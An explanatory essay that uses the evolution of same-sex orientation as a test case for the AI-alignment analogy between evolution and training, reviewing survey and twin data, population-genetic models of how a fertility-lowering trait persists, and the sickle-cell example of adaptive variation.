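# Misgeneralized values or adaptive variation? The evolution of same-sex orientation as a test case

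## A common trait that lowers fertility, and four ways to read it

Same-sex orientation is a lasting sexual attraction mainly or only to one's own sex. A few percent of people in surveyed countries report it, and on average they have fewer children than heterosexual people. Genetic differences partly explain why some people have this orientation and others do not. The combination puzzles evolutionary biologists because natural selection tends to remove inherited traits that lower reproduction. For decades they have proposed explanations and tested them against family records, surveys, genomes and the behavior of other animals.

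More recently, the question has also come up in AI alignment, where researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. These researchers sometimes compare training an AI system to human evolution. In that comparison, same-sex orientation can look like a case of evolution missing its target, but whether it is one depends on the biology.

### Selection without intentions

Natural selection is an optimizer only in a limited sense. Gene variants arise by random mutation. Carriers of some variants leave more surviving offspring than carriers of others, and the offspring inherit those variants, which become common over many generations. Bodies end up looking as if someone had designed them to reproduce, though nobody did. Selection's "goal" can only mean the quantity that this process tends to raise.

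That quantity is fitness, the expected contribution of an individual or a gene variant to later generations. Because fitness is an expected value, identical twins have the same fitness even if lightning kills one of them in childhood. Inclusive fitness adds an individual's effects on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by relatedness. Relatedness is ½ between parent and child and ¼ between a man and his full sibling's child. So if a man has one child fewer, but his help lets his siblings raise two more than they otherwise would, his inclusive fitness is unchanged (2 × ¼ = ½).

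An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped its bearers' ancestors reproduce, like the thick winter coat of an arctic fox. A by-product exists because of selection on something else and has no function of its own. A comment under Bet On It's *LGB Fertility* gives male nipples as an example: they do nothing useful for men and carry a small risk of cancer, but the advantage of reliably building working breasts in women far outweighs that risk.

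Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that is associated with genetic differences between people. It is easy to confuse with whether genes affect the trait at all. Genes cause hands to develop five fingers, yet the heritability of finger number among adults is low because accidents cause most missing fingers.

### How common, how costly, how heritable

Any count of gay people depends on whether the survey measures orientation, behavior or identity. Orientation is a pattern of attraction, behavior is sexual contact regardless of attraction, and identity is the label a person adopts. Two large surveys show that the three overlap only in part. *Sexual identity, attraction and behaviour in Britain* covers people aged 16 to 74. *Prevalence of Sexual Orientation Across 28 Nations* (Rahman, Xu and colleagues, 2019) averages national rates from 191,088 responses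 to a 2005 BBC internet survey.

| Survey and measure | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: gay, lesbian or bisexual identity | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Britain: any same-sex attraction | 6.5% | 11.5% |
| Britain: ever had same-sex genital contact | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues: gay or lesbian identity | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues: bisexual identity | 5.1% | 7.2% |
| Rahman and colleagues: strong same-sex attraction | 7.2% | 6.5% |

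"Strong same-sex attraction" means a score of 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale of attraction to one's own sex. The score ignores attraction to the other sex, so even this category includes some bisexual people and does not quite match the trait in question. Estimates also vary considerably with the definition used. In *Population Percentage and Population Size of Men Who Have Sex With Men*, which pools American surveys from 2017 to 2021, 3.4% of men were gay or bisexual by identity and 4.9% by attraction. The second figure rises to 9.3% if it includes men who are "mostly attracted to women".

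Rahman and colleagues also tested whether rates followed a nation's gender equality, wealth or individualism, and found no convincing link. After they allowed for these factors, differences between nations accounted for about 1% or less of the remaining variation. This consistency is limited evidence against the idea that the trait is a local product of modern Western culture. The respondents were BBC users who read English, mostly young and well educated, and such people may differ less from nation to nation than their compatriots do.

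Different lines of research measure different aspects of same-sex orientation. Twin studies have often asked about attraction. Researchers who count older brothers usually compare androphilic men, who are attracted to adult males, with gynephilic men, who are attracted to adult females. Geneticists have mostly had to work with behavior. *Large-Scale GWAS Reveals Insights into the Genetic Architecture of Same-Sex Sexual Behavior* (Ganna, Verweij and colleagues, 2019), the largest genome study so far, analyzed 477,522 people and mainly compared those who had ever had a same-sex partner with those who never had. Researchers who study other animals also nearly always record behavior.

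The psychologist Diamond (2026), in *Mining the Gaps*, thinks measurement is only part of the problem. In laboratory tests, heterosexual women show genital arousal to erotic videos of both sexes, and the arousal women report often differs from what the instruments record. She concludes that "sexual orientation" names several patterns with separate causes. If she is right, a single evolutionary explanation may not cover them all.

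The evidence for lower fertility is strongest for men. *The role of miscarriage and sororal birth order in male same-sex orientation* (Raymond, Aguerre and colleagues, 2026) cites four earlier studies in which androphilic men had 30 to 100% fewer children. It contrasts this with a prevalence of 2 to 6% in Western countries, which is high for a trait that lowers fertility so much. Lesbians also have fewer children than heterosexual women, according to a review by Thomas Felesina and Brendan Zietsch that the psychologist Stewart-Williams summarizes in *The genetics of same sex sexual orientation*.

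A lasting lack of interest in the other sex lowers fertility much more than same-sex contact itself does. Stewart-Williams, in *An Evolutionary Enigma*, points out that an occasional same-sex encounter should hardly change how many children a person has. He adds that even people with no interest in the other sex sometimes have children where the pressure to marry is strong. Social custom may therefore explain some of the spread in the measured reduction in fertility, from 30 to 100%, and the reduction in ancestral societies could have been smaller or larger than any measured today.

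Selection can act against a trait that lowers fertility only to the extent that the trait is heritable, and the evidence that same-sex orientation is heritable comes mainly from twins. Identical twins share practically all their gene variants, and fraternal twins share about half of those that differ between people, so doubling the difference between the two groups' correlations gives a rough estimate of heritability. If identical twins correlated at 0.45 on a measure of attraction and fraternal twins at 0.30, the estimate would be 2 × (0.45 − 0.30), or 30%. The method assumes that families don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait.

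Published heritability estimates vary widely. The review *Unraveling the Genetics of Sexual Orientation* (2026) gives ranges of 31 to 74% for males and 27 to 76% for females across twin and related designs. Studies that sample twins from the general population give lower estimates, about 15 to 39% for men according to *Biodevelopmental Correlates of Sexual Orientation in Men*. These studies deserve more weight, since twins who answer an advertisement may do so because they are alike. For women, Burri, Cherkas and colleagues (2011), in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Female Sexual Orientation*, estimated 25% for sexual attraction among 4,426 British twins. Felesina and Zietsch settle on around 30%, which seems a fair working figure.

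Most of the remaining variation is associated with environmental differences between twins in the same family. "Environment" here covers anything that is not inherited, including events in the womb, chance in development and measurement error. Stewart-Williams therefore asks why selection has not removed the genes, to the extent that orientation is genetic, and why it has not made the development of heterosexuality more robust against disturbance, to the extent that it isn't.

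A rough calculation shows how much the genetic half depends on the size of each variant's effect. Suppose that 3% of people are gay and have half as many children as others. A rare variant that made every carrier gay would halve in frequency in a single generation. A variant that only raised a carrier's chance of being gay from 3% to 3.3% would leave carriers with 0.003 × 0.5, or 0.15%, fewer children on average. With nothing to offset that loss, it would take about 460 generations, more than 11,000 years, to halve. A single gene that made its carriers gay would therefore be almost impossible to explain without some large benefit. Thousands of variants with tiny effects are much easier to explain, though even a small steady loss adds up over evolutionary time.

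### How the case entered AI alignment

*Indirect lessons from human alignment*, by dynomight, sets out a version of the usual comparison between evolution and AI training. In this comparison, evolution is an "outer optimizer" that pushes toward reproductive fitness, and people are "inner optimizers" who do what feels good. Evolution shaped what feels good, yet people do not maximize their fitness and birth rates are falling. On this view, evolution failed, so aligning an intelligent system with a goal must be hard. Writers on alignment disagree about whether evolution and AI training are similar enough for any such lesson.

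Goal misgeneralization is the failure that most worries people here. A trained system keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues something other than the intended goal, even though its training rewarded that goal. "Value misgeneralization" is the same failure applied to values. Researchers have produced goal misgeneralization in small AI systems whose intended goals they knew. The standard human parallel is contraception. For most of human history, wanting sex led to children. People then invented ways to have sex without having children, and they went on wanting sex.

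Same-sex orientation does not fit that pattern so neatly, because men and women, unlike contraceptives, are not new to the species. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander ran into the same difficulty in a 2023 essay on fetishes and AI on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He noted that a foot fetish can't be a response to a changed environment, because women had feet in the ancestral environment too.

Alexander's answer was that the generalization happens during each person's childhood. A genome contains no concepts such as "man" or "woman", which a brain learns as it grows up. The genome can at most supply hints, perhaps a pleasant response to certain curves or to smooth skin, and each brain has to infer the target from those hints and its own experience. Most brains arrive somewhere near procreative sex, but some fix on an incidental feature. Latex, on this account, is an exaggerated version of smooth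 skin. Alexander mentions same-sex orientation in the essay only in a parenthesis, saying that in 3% of men the genomic message picks out the concept of men instead of women.

Alexander labels his stories about particular fetishes as speculation without evidence, and he offers no such story about orientation. His account also covers only how a brain acquires its sexual target, not why the genes and developmental processes that sometimes lead to a same-sex target have lasted. Such a mechanism could operate whether selection favored the outcome, was unable to prevent it, or did not act on it, so calling the outcome a failed generalization assumes an answer to why those genes and processes have lasted.

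The AI researcher Beren Millidge drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *Human sexuality as test case for alignment* (Beren, 2022). Millidge was struck by how well evolution had done. The sex drive switches on around puberty, after a decade of learning that the genome could not control. People start to want sex before they have had any, so the desire cannot simply be a habit built up by reward. It is strong, it survives bad first experiences, and in almost everyone it settles on partners with whom ancestral humans could have had children. The essay treats homosexuality, asexuality and unusual sexual interests as deviations, on the stated assumption that evolution "wants" heterosexual sex that leads to children.

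Millidge also posted the essay on a discussion forum, with a note that put evolution's success rate at over 95%. British figures on sexual identity support that number, but those in the BBC survey are lower. In that survey, 90% of men called themselves heterosexual, and 83% of men and 66% of women reported little or no attraction to their own sex. Whether the additional people in the BBC survey count as failures of evolution depends on whether their attractions lead them to have fewer children, and for many bisexual people they may not.

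Readers of the forum version challenged the assumption. One wrote that sex also bonds people socially and that biologists have proposed several advantages for non-heterosexual sex. Millidge replied that the essay had deliberately assumed the worst case for evolution, and that none of the proposed advantages seemed very convincing, though Millidge had not studied them in depth. Millidge conceded that if selection had set the proportion of gay people at the level that maximizes inclusive fitness, taking bonding and extra childcare into account, the case would be evidence of much better alignment than the essay had claimed.

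That concession matters because prevalence alone cannot show whether evolution succeeded or failed. The same few percent of people count as evolution's misses on one view of the biology and as proof of its precision on another. Another reader doubted that the other 95% were successes either, since heterosexual desire is only a proxy for fitness, not a desire for fitness.

### Four readings

The simplest reading is that same-sex orientation is an error. Development usually directs attraction toward the other sex but sometimes does not. This improves no one's fitness, and selection has not corrected it because a correction is slow, out of reach or harmful to fertility overall. The comment that offered male nipples as a parallel takes the last view, that any small change to the sexual drive that produced fewer gay people would reduce fertility more than it raised it. Its argument is that homosexual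 attraction occurs in many species and selection would otherwise have removed it, which is circular. Still, the comparison with misgeneralization fits the error reading best. That reading predicts that nobody will find a compensating benefit.

Alternatively, the orientation may be a by-product of genes that help other carriers reproduce. A variant might make some people slightly more likely to be gay and many more people slightly more successful with the other sex. Zietsch, Sidari and colleagues (2021) report signs of such a mating advantage among people who have had only opposite-sex partners. On this reading, the genes are passed on successfully, so a person's having no children counts as a failure only if evolution is taken to "align" individuals rather than gene variants.

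Selection may also favor the variation itself. Families or lineages in which a few members are gay would then leave more descendants than those in which none are, perhaps because the gay members help raise their relatives' children. This can look much like the previous reading, since both involve a benefit, but they differ in what would happen if we could remove the orientation and keep the genes' other effects. The family would have more descendants if the orientation is only a side effect that lowers fertility, and fewer if selection maintains the variation itself.

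Finally, there may be no deviation, because people misread the goal. Calling same-sex orientation a failure assumes that selection's target was heterosexual sex in every individual, and no designer exists who could confirm that. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Fetishes*, a reader argues that sex in complex social species includes display, roles and ritual, so much of what looks like a misfire is part of its ordinary function. Alexander replies that this does not explain people who can respond only to their fetish, and the same reply has some force against a purely social explanation of exclusive same-sex attraction. Another version of this reading doubts that the trait lowered fertility much. Beren's essay notes in a footnote that modern ideas of homosexuality are only a few generations old, and that men in ancient Greece, for example, seem to have had both male lovers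 and children. If that was the usual pattern, there was little for selection to act against.

None of these readings bears on anyone's worth or rights. The biologist Coyne (2025) argues in *Same-sex sexual behavior documented in many mammals* that nature is a poor guide to morality, because infanticide and robbery occur in nature too.

One reading doesn't have to fit everyone. Song and Zhang (2024) found that bisexual behavior and exclusive same-sex behavior are genetically distinct, and that in men the genetic tendency toward bisexual behavior is associated with having more children. Bisexual behavior in men could be a side effect of variants that increase reproduction, while exclusive attraction to men could be a real reproductive disadvantage that remains unexplained. Women may need a different explanation, and most of these studies cover them less well.

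## Mathematical models of how a costly trait can persist

Population geneticists model selection by assigning an average number of surviving offspring to each genotype (combination of gene variants), then calculating how common each variant becomes from one generation to the next. They can use these calculations to work out how large a benefit a proposed explanation of same-sex orientation needs and who would have to receive it, but not to determine why the orientation exists. For some proposals, the required benefit is implausibly large.

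Most of the models below follow a single locus, or position in the genome, with two variants, A and a. A person inherits one copy from each parent, so they are AA, Aa or aa. If a has frequency q and people mate at random, a fraction q² are aa and 2q(1 − q) are Aa. A recessive variant affects only people with two copies, while a dominant one has its full effect with a single copy. The examples mostly use a cost of 0.8, meaning 80% fewer children. *Genetic models of homosexuality* (Gavrilets and Rice, 2006) gives this as the upper end of the range for some modern Western societies.

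### Mutation against selection

Selection never completely removes a harmful variant, because mutation keeps producing new copies. Suppose that mutation turns A into a at a rate μ per generation, and that people with two copies of a have a fraction s fewer children. If q is the frequency of a, selection lowers q by about sq² each generation and mutation raises it by about μ. These changes cancel when q², the share of people with the trait, equals μ/s. With a mutation rate of 1 in 100,000 and s = 0.8, that share is 0.0000125, or about 1 person in 80,000.

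Reaching 2% would take about 1,600 such loci, each able to produce the orientation by itself. Identical twins would then always have the same orientation, but they often differ. Gavrilets and Rice judged that mutation could not plausibly explain how common homosexuality is, even if homosexuality reduced fertility only slightly.

That judgment is less secure if thousands of variants each slightly change the odds of having the trait. Geneticists usually describe such traits with a liability threshold model, in which many small genetic and environmental influences add up and the trait appears in people whose total exceeds a threshold. In *Mutation–selection–drift balance models of complex diseases*, Berg, Li and colleagues add mutation, selection and chance to this model to study diseases that involve many variants and substantially lower fitness. They note that earlier models of the balance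 between mutation, selection and chance covered only single-gene diseases.

A variant with a small effect can become much more common than one that produces the trait by itself. The variant in the earlier example, which raises a carrier's chance of being gay from 3% to 3.3%, reduces carriers' average number of children by only 0.15%. When a single copy reduces the number of children by a fraction s, the variant's equilibrium frequency is q = μ/s, here 0.00001/0.0015, or about 0.7%. With 5,000 loci like this one, the average person would carry about 67 such variants.

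Keller and Miller (2006), in *Resolving the paradox of common, harmful, heritable mental disorders*, used this reasoning to explain schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. They compared three explanations for why the genetic variants behind these disorders persist: the variants did no harm among our ancestors, balancing selection kept them because they sometimes raised fitness, or mutation replenishes them across thousands of genes. Same-sex orientation is not a disorder, but the same arithmetic applies because it depends only on how common and heritable a trait is and how much it reduces fertility.

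They rejected ancestral neutrality partly because it doesn't explain why a trait would stay rare, and partly because the trait's effect on fitness would have to be implausibly small. We can estimate how small for same-sex orientation. Chance outweighs selection when a variant reduces fitness by less than roughly 1/(2N), where N is the effective population size. Geneticists often put N near 10,000 for ancestral humans, which makes the limit 0.005%. Suppose that 10,000 variants, each at a frequency of one half, equally account for the 30% heritability of a trait found in 3% of people. Each copy then raises the chance of the trait by about 0.05 percentage points. If people with the trait have 80% fewer children, selection against each variant is about eight times the limit. The variants would be effectively neutral only if gay people in ancestral populations had less than about 10% fewer children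 than others. That is conceivable if nearly everyone married and had children regardless of their attractions, but nobody has measured it.

Keller and Miller objected that balancing selection tends to produce either a flexible response to circumstances, which would show no heritability, or common variants, which they thought psychiatric geneticists would already have found. They favored mutation because it fit how common psychiatric disorders are, how much they reduce fitness, the likely rarity of the variants involved, and the higher risk after brain trauma, after inbreeding and with older fathers. Older fathers pass on more new mutations, and inbreeding exposes recessive ones. If mutation also explained same-sex orientation, the trait should be more common among people with older fathers or closely related parents, and rare variants should account for much of its heritability. Finding mainly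 common variants, or no effect of the father's age or the parents' relatedness, would count against this explanation.

In *A century of theories of balancing selection* (2026), Ruzicka, Zwoinska and colleagues note that throughout nature, in birds, mammals, flies and flowering plants, individuals differ genetically in their ability to survive and reproduce. Some heritable low fitness is therefore normal, so a heritable trait that lowers fertility may not be a paradox and is not in itself evidence of a hidden benefit. But Ruzicka and colleagues also say that mutation alone cannot account for all the genetic variation in fitness, and that how much balancing selection contributes remains unresolved. Mutation is therefore a reasonable but weak default explanation for same-sex orientation.

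Ryabko and Reznikova (2015), in *On the evolutionary origins of differences in sexual preferences*, object that random errors should not produce the same result in many distantly related species. This objection is weaker if mutations can change sexual preference in only a few ways. Where males and females share most of their genes but develop differently, many separate disturbances could lead to the same few outcomes, including attraction to one's own sex, to both or to neither.

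### Heterozygote advantage

Selection itself can maintain a costly variant if people with one copy do better than people with either two or none. Geneticists call this heterozygote advantage, or overdominance. Let Aa have fitness 1, AA fitness 1 − s and aa fitness 1 − t. A copy of A finds itself next to another A with probability 1 − q, so its average fitness is 1 − s(1 − q). A copy of a finds itself next to another a with probability q, so its average fitness is 1 − tq. The frequencies stop changing when the two averages are equal:

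s(1 − q) = tq, so q = s/(s + t)

While the allele a is rare, nearly all its copies are in Aa people, who have more surviving children than average, so it spreads. As it becomes common, a larger share of its copies are in aa people and its advantage shrinks.

Now suppose that aa people are the ones with the orientation, that they make up 2.5% of the population, and that t = 0.8. Then q is the square root of 0.025, or 0.158, and s must be 0.8 × 0.158/0.842, or about 0.15. The 27% of people with one copy would have about 18% more children than the 71% with none. If the variant affected only men, the same figures would apply among men. Compared with a population in which everyone had as many children as people with one copy, the 71% would account for about five times as many missing births as the people with the orientation, because there are so many more of them.

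This single-locus version is almost certainly false. If it were true, identical twins would always have the same orientation, and about a third of gay men's brothers would be gay. A variant at 16% frequency with so large an effect would also be among the easiest for geneticists to find. Spreading the advantage over many loci avoids these problems, but each locus then needs its own heterozygote advantage.

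Gavrilets and Rice examined a variant that helps women with one or two copies and men with one copy, but lowers the fertility of men with two. Such a variant can spread until it replaces the alternative, leaving no genetic variation. A larger drop in fertility among men with two copies therefore makes it easier for both variants to persist. If those men have no children, both variants always persist.

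### Costs in one sex, benefits in the other

In sexually antagonistic selection, a variant raises fitness in one sex and lowers it in the other. The usual proposal for male same-sex orientation is that a variant reduces men's fertility by C and increases women's by G.

On an autosome, meaning any chromosome other than X and Y, the two effects have to match closely. If one copy has half the effect of two in both sexes, both variants persist only when

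C < G < C/(1 − 2C)

If a variant lowers men's fitness by 2%, it must raise women's by between 2% and 2.08% for both it and the alternative variant to persist. It disappears if the gain is smaller and replaces the alternative if the gain is larger. The upper limit vanishes once men's loss reaches 50%, but few variants have effects that large. The range also widens greatly if the variant is dominant in the sex it helps and recessive in the sex it harms. Gavrilets and Rice found that with complete dominance in women and complete recessiveness in men, both variants persist however large the gain and the loss.

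The X chromosome offers an easier route. Women have two X chromosomes and men have one, so an X-linked variant spends two thirds of its time in women, and a modest gain to them can offset a larger loss to men. Suppose that a fifth of men with the variant are gay and have 80% fewer children, so that C = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and that one copy gives women the full benefit. The variant spreads if G exceeds C/(2 − C), which is 8.7%. Once it is common, most women already have a copy and a second does nothing more for them, while each copy in a man still has its cost. The variant therefore settles at

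q = 1 − C(1 + G)/(2G)

| Extra children for women with the variant | Share of X chromosomes with it | Share of men who are gay because of it |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 12% | 2.4% |
| 12% | 25% | 5.1% |
| 20% | 52% | 10.4% |

The second row is close to the observed prevalence. Gavrilets and Rice concluded more generally that sexual antagonism maintains variation much more easily on the X chromosome than on autosomes, and that overdominance does so more easily on autosomes. Finding several relevant loci on the X chromosome would therefore be strong evidence for sexual antagonism. Finding mostly autosomal loci would favor overdominance only weakly, because most genes are autosomal.

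Their discussion also states that an X-linked variant behind male homosexuality should be recessive, which seems to be a mistake. While a variant is rare, nearly every woman who has it has only one copy. A recessive variant would have no effect in those women, so it could not spread.

The table also shows that a small change in women's gain moves the prevalence from zero to 5%. This is a weakness of the model because birth rates have varied far more than that over human history. Camperio Ciani, Cermelli and Zanzotto (2008), in *Sexually Antagonistic Selection in Human Male Homosexuality*, made this objection to one-locus models and looked for a more stable model. They compared eight one-locus and seven two-locus models, giving male carriers 20 to 70% of other men's fertility and female carriers mostly 1.1 to 1.8 times other women's. A successful model had to keep the trait at a low frequency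 as these numbers varied. It also had to reproduce the findings from family studies that gay men have more gay male relatives on their mother's side and that their mothers and maternal aunts have more children.

Every one-locus model failed, and the two models that succeeded both have two loci, sexually antagonistic effects and at least one locus on the X chromosome. In the better of the two, both loci are on the X chromosome, and a variant at one has no effect unless a dominant "activator" variant is present at the other. The trait then persists at a low frequency even when the fertility of male and female carriers varies widely.

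Camperio Ciani and colleagues went too far in concluding that they had firmly established male homosexuality as a sexually antagonistic trait. They excluded models based on male heterozygote advantage because these could not reproduce the excess of gay relatives on the mother's side, a reason that holds only if the excess is real. Several large recent studies have also not found the extra children among maternal relatives. In *The motivational architecture of sexual orientation across development and evolutionary persistence* (2026), Camperio Ciani now presents the X-linked model as one falsifiable possibility among many small genetic effects. The model predicts more children among women on the mother's side of the family and little or no increase on the father's side. Repeated failure to find that pattern would undermine the model without showing that orientation isn't heritable.

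*The maintenance of genetic polymorphism underlying sexually antagonistic traits* (Flintham, Savolainen and colleagues, 2024) poses a more general challenge. The researchers modeled a continuous trait with a different best value for each sex, influenced either by many loci or by a single locus where mutation kept supplying new variants. Usually the population evolved to a compromise value and stayed there, with almost everyone carrying the same variants. Genetic variation persisted for long only when the conflict was very strong and fertility rose ever more steeply as individuals approached their own sex's best value. Variation lasted in one simulation where individuals at the other sex's best value lost 90% of their fertility, but it did not last when the loss was 5%.

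Flintham and colleagues also assumed that every variant affects the trait equally in both sexes, which favors lasting variation more than any other assumption. Without it, variants with different effects in men and women would spread and resolve the conflict between the sexes. Ryabko and Reznikova similarly argue that if a gene helps women and harms men, an adaptation that switches it off in men should eventually evolve. Because many variants influence orientation, these results considerably weaken the case for sexual antagonism, at least for loci outside the sex chromosomes.

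### Trade-offs within a life, and the value of being rare

A variant's benefits and harms can fall on the same sex. In antagonistic pleiotropy, one variant has several effects, some that raise fitness and some that lower it. The benefit can be tiny if many people share it. If being gay halves the number of children a person has, the variant that raises the chance of being gay from 3% to 3.3% breaks even when its other carriers have about 0.16% more children. With an average of two children per person, that is one extra child for every 320 or so heterosexual carriers. No family survey could detect such a difference, so only very large genetic studies can test the idea. Camperio Ciani describes simulations by Zietsch and colleagues in which a mating advantage of this kind could help the variants persist.

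Breaking even is not the same as maintaining variation, though. If the benefit is slightly too small, the variant slowly disappears, and if it is slightly too large, everyone ends up with it. Ruzicka and colleagues point out that theorists have long found trade-offs more likely to eliminate variation than to preserve it. Their general model shows what else is needed. Suppose that one variant costs s₁ in one setting, the other costs s₂ in another, and a single copy has fractions h₁ and h₂ of those costs. If the settings count equally, people with one copy of each do best overall when

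h₁s₁ + h₂s₂ is less than the smaller of s₁ and s₂

If two copies of one variant reduce fitness by 1%, two copies of the other reduce it by 0.8%, and a single copy of either has half its full effect, the left side is 0.9% and one variant replaces the other. If a single copy has only 30% of the full effect, the left side is 0.54% and both variants persist. For both to persist, each variant must be partly recessive where it does harm, and nobody has shown this for variants linked to orientation.

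A variant that spreads to everyone no longer contributes to heritability, but it could still make same-sex attraction somewhat more likely to develop in anyone. This could help explain why the trait exists at all, but not why genetic differences predict who has it.

Variation persists more easily if a trait is most beneficial when it is rare. Suppose that a gay person's help to relatives is worth b children of their own when hardly anyone is gay, and that this value falls by d times the trait's prevalence. If gay people have c fewer children on average, the trait settles at a prevalence of (b − c)/d. With b = 1, c = 0.8 and d = 10, that is 2%. A family's first childless uncle might well be more useful than its third. A benefit that stays the same however many gay relatives a family has would count against this model, and a benefit well below c even where such relatives are rare would rule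 it out.

Ryabko and Reznikova propose a benefit through mate choice instead. Popular individuals can be choosy, so a lack of interest in the other sex may come to signal popularity and become attractive in itself. Sexual selection can then exaggerate it, as it exaggerated the peacock's tail, until the missed matings cancel the gain from popularity. They say the process leaves individuals with average reproductive success and cannot produce complete aversion to the other sex without some outside force. It therefore does not explain a lasting orientation that lowers fertility by 30% or more.

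### An epigenetic by-product

In *Homosexuality as a consequence of epigenetically canalized sexual development*, Rice, Friberg and Gavrilets (2012) try to explain why homosexuality runs in families and appears substantially heritable, even though identical twins often differ and geneticists had not found associated DNA markers. They suggest that families pass it on partly through epigenetic marks, which are chemical marks that change how genes work without changing the DNA sequence.

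In *Homosexuality via canalized sexual development*, Rice, Friberg and Gavrilets (2013) propose a model in which early embryos acquire marks that depend on whether they have XX or XY chromosomes. The marks make XY fetuses more sensitive to testosterone and XX fetuses less so, which keeps sexual development on course when hormone levels vary. Embryos normally get a fresh set each generation, but in the model some marks occasionally carry over from parent to child. A son may then inherit marks that suited his mother's development, or a daughter marks that suited her father's. As a result, some traits develop in the direction typical of the other sex while the rest of the body does not, and same-sex attraction is one possible result.

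A simplified calculation shows why selection might not eliminate this. Suppose a gene for laying down marks gives each carrier a benefit b, the marks carry over to a child of the other sex with probability e, and an affected child loses a fraction c of fertility. Half of a parent's children are of the other sex, so the gene spreads if b > ec/2. With e = 3% and c = 0.8, a benefit above 1.2% is enough. Once everyone has the gene, about 3% of men and 3% of women are gay, though they don't benefit from the marks they inherited.

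By the same figures, a variant that erased the marks more reliably, without weakening their protective effect, would gain up to 1.2%, which is strong selection by the standards of this section. This is a problem for the model unless there is some reason why better erasure is difficult or harmful. The model also predicts a molecular difference, in addition to patterns in family trees. Gay people should more often carry marks left over from the parent of the other sex. If researchers could measure the relevant marks in the relevant tissue and found no such difference, the model would be wrong.

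### Bet-hedging

Producing several kinds of offspring can be advantageous even when one kind does worse on average. In a simple model of a desert plant, each seed either germinates or stays dormant. A germinating seed yields 4 new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and a dormant seed survives either kind of year with probability 0.9. Good and bad years are equally likely.

If half the seeds germinate, the population multiplies by 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 2.45 in a good year and by 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 in a bad one. Long-run growth depends on the product of the yearly figures, so the average per year is the square root of 2.45 × 0.45, or 1.05. If every seed germinates, the average yield is higher, at 2 seeds, but the first bad year wipes out the population. If none germinates, the population shrinks to 0.9 times its size each year. Growth is highest, at 1.08 a year, when about 35% germinate.

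Bet-hedging can explain a minority with few offspring as part of a successful strategy, but only if that minority does better than the majority in some conditions. Dormant seeds, for example, do better than germinating seeds in bad years. If gay people have 80% fewer children in good and bad times alike, a lineage in which a share x of members are gay has its growth reduced by a fraction 0.8x in every generation, and bet-hedging gives it no advantage.

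For the trait to persist this way, gay members would have to greatly improve their lineage's survival in hard times. Suppose that 3% of a lineage is gay and half of all generations are bad. In each bad generation, the lineage must do about 5% better than it otherwise would, so each gay member must save the equivalent of about 1.7 other people's entire reproduction. If only one generation in ten is bad, that figure rises to about 9.

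It is hard to name a human environment that fits. Recurrent famine or epidemics might fit if children survived mainly where an adult without small children could feed or nurse them. The benefit would then come from helping relatives, and researchers could look for that help directly. Also, unlike seeds, which either germinate or stay dormant before the rains come, people can postpone having children when conditions are bad and have them later. Postponing protects a lineage while sacrificing much less reproduction than a lifelong orientation that develops before conditions are known.

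Even a successful hedge would explain only part of the evidence. In the plant example, genetically identical seeds behave differently by chance. A similar mechanism in humans could explain differences between identical twins, but not the roughly 30% of variation associated with genetic differences.

### Who has to benefit

Explanations of same-sex orientation often refer to a benefit without specifying who receives it. When mutation alone maintains a variant that reduces reproduction, nobody benefits. Its copies do worse than the alternative, and new mutations replace those that selection removes. In the other genetic models above, a variant persists because its copies, averaged over everyone who carries them, do at least as well as the alternative. The people with the orientation need not benefit. In the X-linked example with a 10% gain for women, gay men have 80% fewer children, but the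 variant persists because women who carry it have more.

A benefit to the family is a separate case, and family members can have conflicting interests. Suppose that a man has one child fewer and his help lets his full siblings raise 1.5 more. His parents gain half a grandchild. But weighted by their relatedness to him, the 1.5 nieces and nephews count for 0.375 and the lost child for 0.5, so he has a net loss. A variant could therefore spread if it acted in parents to steer a child toward helping, but not if it acted in the child. Ryabko and Reznikova mention an old proposal that parents manipulate a child into giving up reproduction to help relatives. They also consider the idea that childless relatives help merely by leaving more food or space for others. They argue that a parent gains little from this, because a child who neither reproduces nor helps the family does nothing to pass on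 the parent's genes.

Explanations based on benefits to a whole group or species face a more serious objection, because people without the variant share the benefit without having fewer children themselves. Imagine a group of 100 in which ten people carry a variant that makes them have 80% fewer children, and everyone in the group raises 20% more children because food goes further. The group grows to about 110 in the next generation, but the carriers have only 2.4 children between them, while the other 90 people have 108. The variant's share falls from 10% to about 2%, and most of the group's advantage disappears with it.

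For this reason, biologists generally reject the claim that a trait exists "for the good of the species". Selection between groups can outweigh selection within them, but only if groups with the variant outgrow the others enough to replace the carriers lost in each generation. This is most likely when groups are small, rarely exchange members and consist largely of relatives, in which case most of the benefit goes to kin anyway.

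Camperio Ciani and colleagues calculated that the genetic factors in their model would raise a population's total fertility, and would raise it proportionally more when birth rates were falling. The increase comes from the extra children of female carriers. The population's higher total fertility plays no part in why the variants persist.

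## Species in which variation has been shown to be adaptive

A model can show that selection could keep a trait in a population even though it reduces reproduction, but showing that this happens takes evidence from real populations. For some traits in other species, and one in humans, biologists have measured the benefit, found the gene or watched the variants rise and fall in frequency. These cases give a standard for judging the evidence on same-sex orientation.

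### Sickle cells and four tests

A change of one DNA letter in a hemoglobin gene produces the sickle-cell variant. People with two copies have sickle-cell disease, which killed most affected African children before modern treatment, while people with one copy are usually healthy. Anthony Allison, in *Protection Afforded by Sickle-Cell Trait Against Subtertian Malarial Infection* (1954), found malaria parasites in 28% of Ugandan children with one copy and 46% of those with none. He also tried to infect 30 men with malaria. Parasites established themselves in 14 of the 15 men without the variant but in 2 of the 15 carriers.

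In *Sickle Cell Trait and the Risk of Plasmodium falciparum Malaria and Other Childhood Diseases*, Williams, Mwangi and colleagues (2005) followed children on the Kenyan coast. They found that one copy of the sickle cell gene gave almost 90% protection against severe malaria and had no significant effect on any other disease. This makes it unlikely that carriers were healthier for some unrelated reason.

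The benefit is also about the right size to explain how common the variant is. If people with two copies leave no children, heterozygote advantage keeps the variant at a frequency of 10% when people without it have 11% fewer surviving children than people with one copy. With 90% protection against death from malaria, that would happen if malaria killed about 12% of the children without the variant, which is plausible for much of Africa's past. Across Africa, the variant is also most common where malaria was worst.

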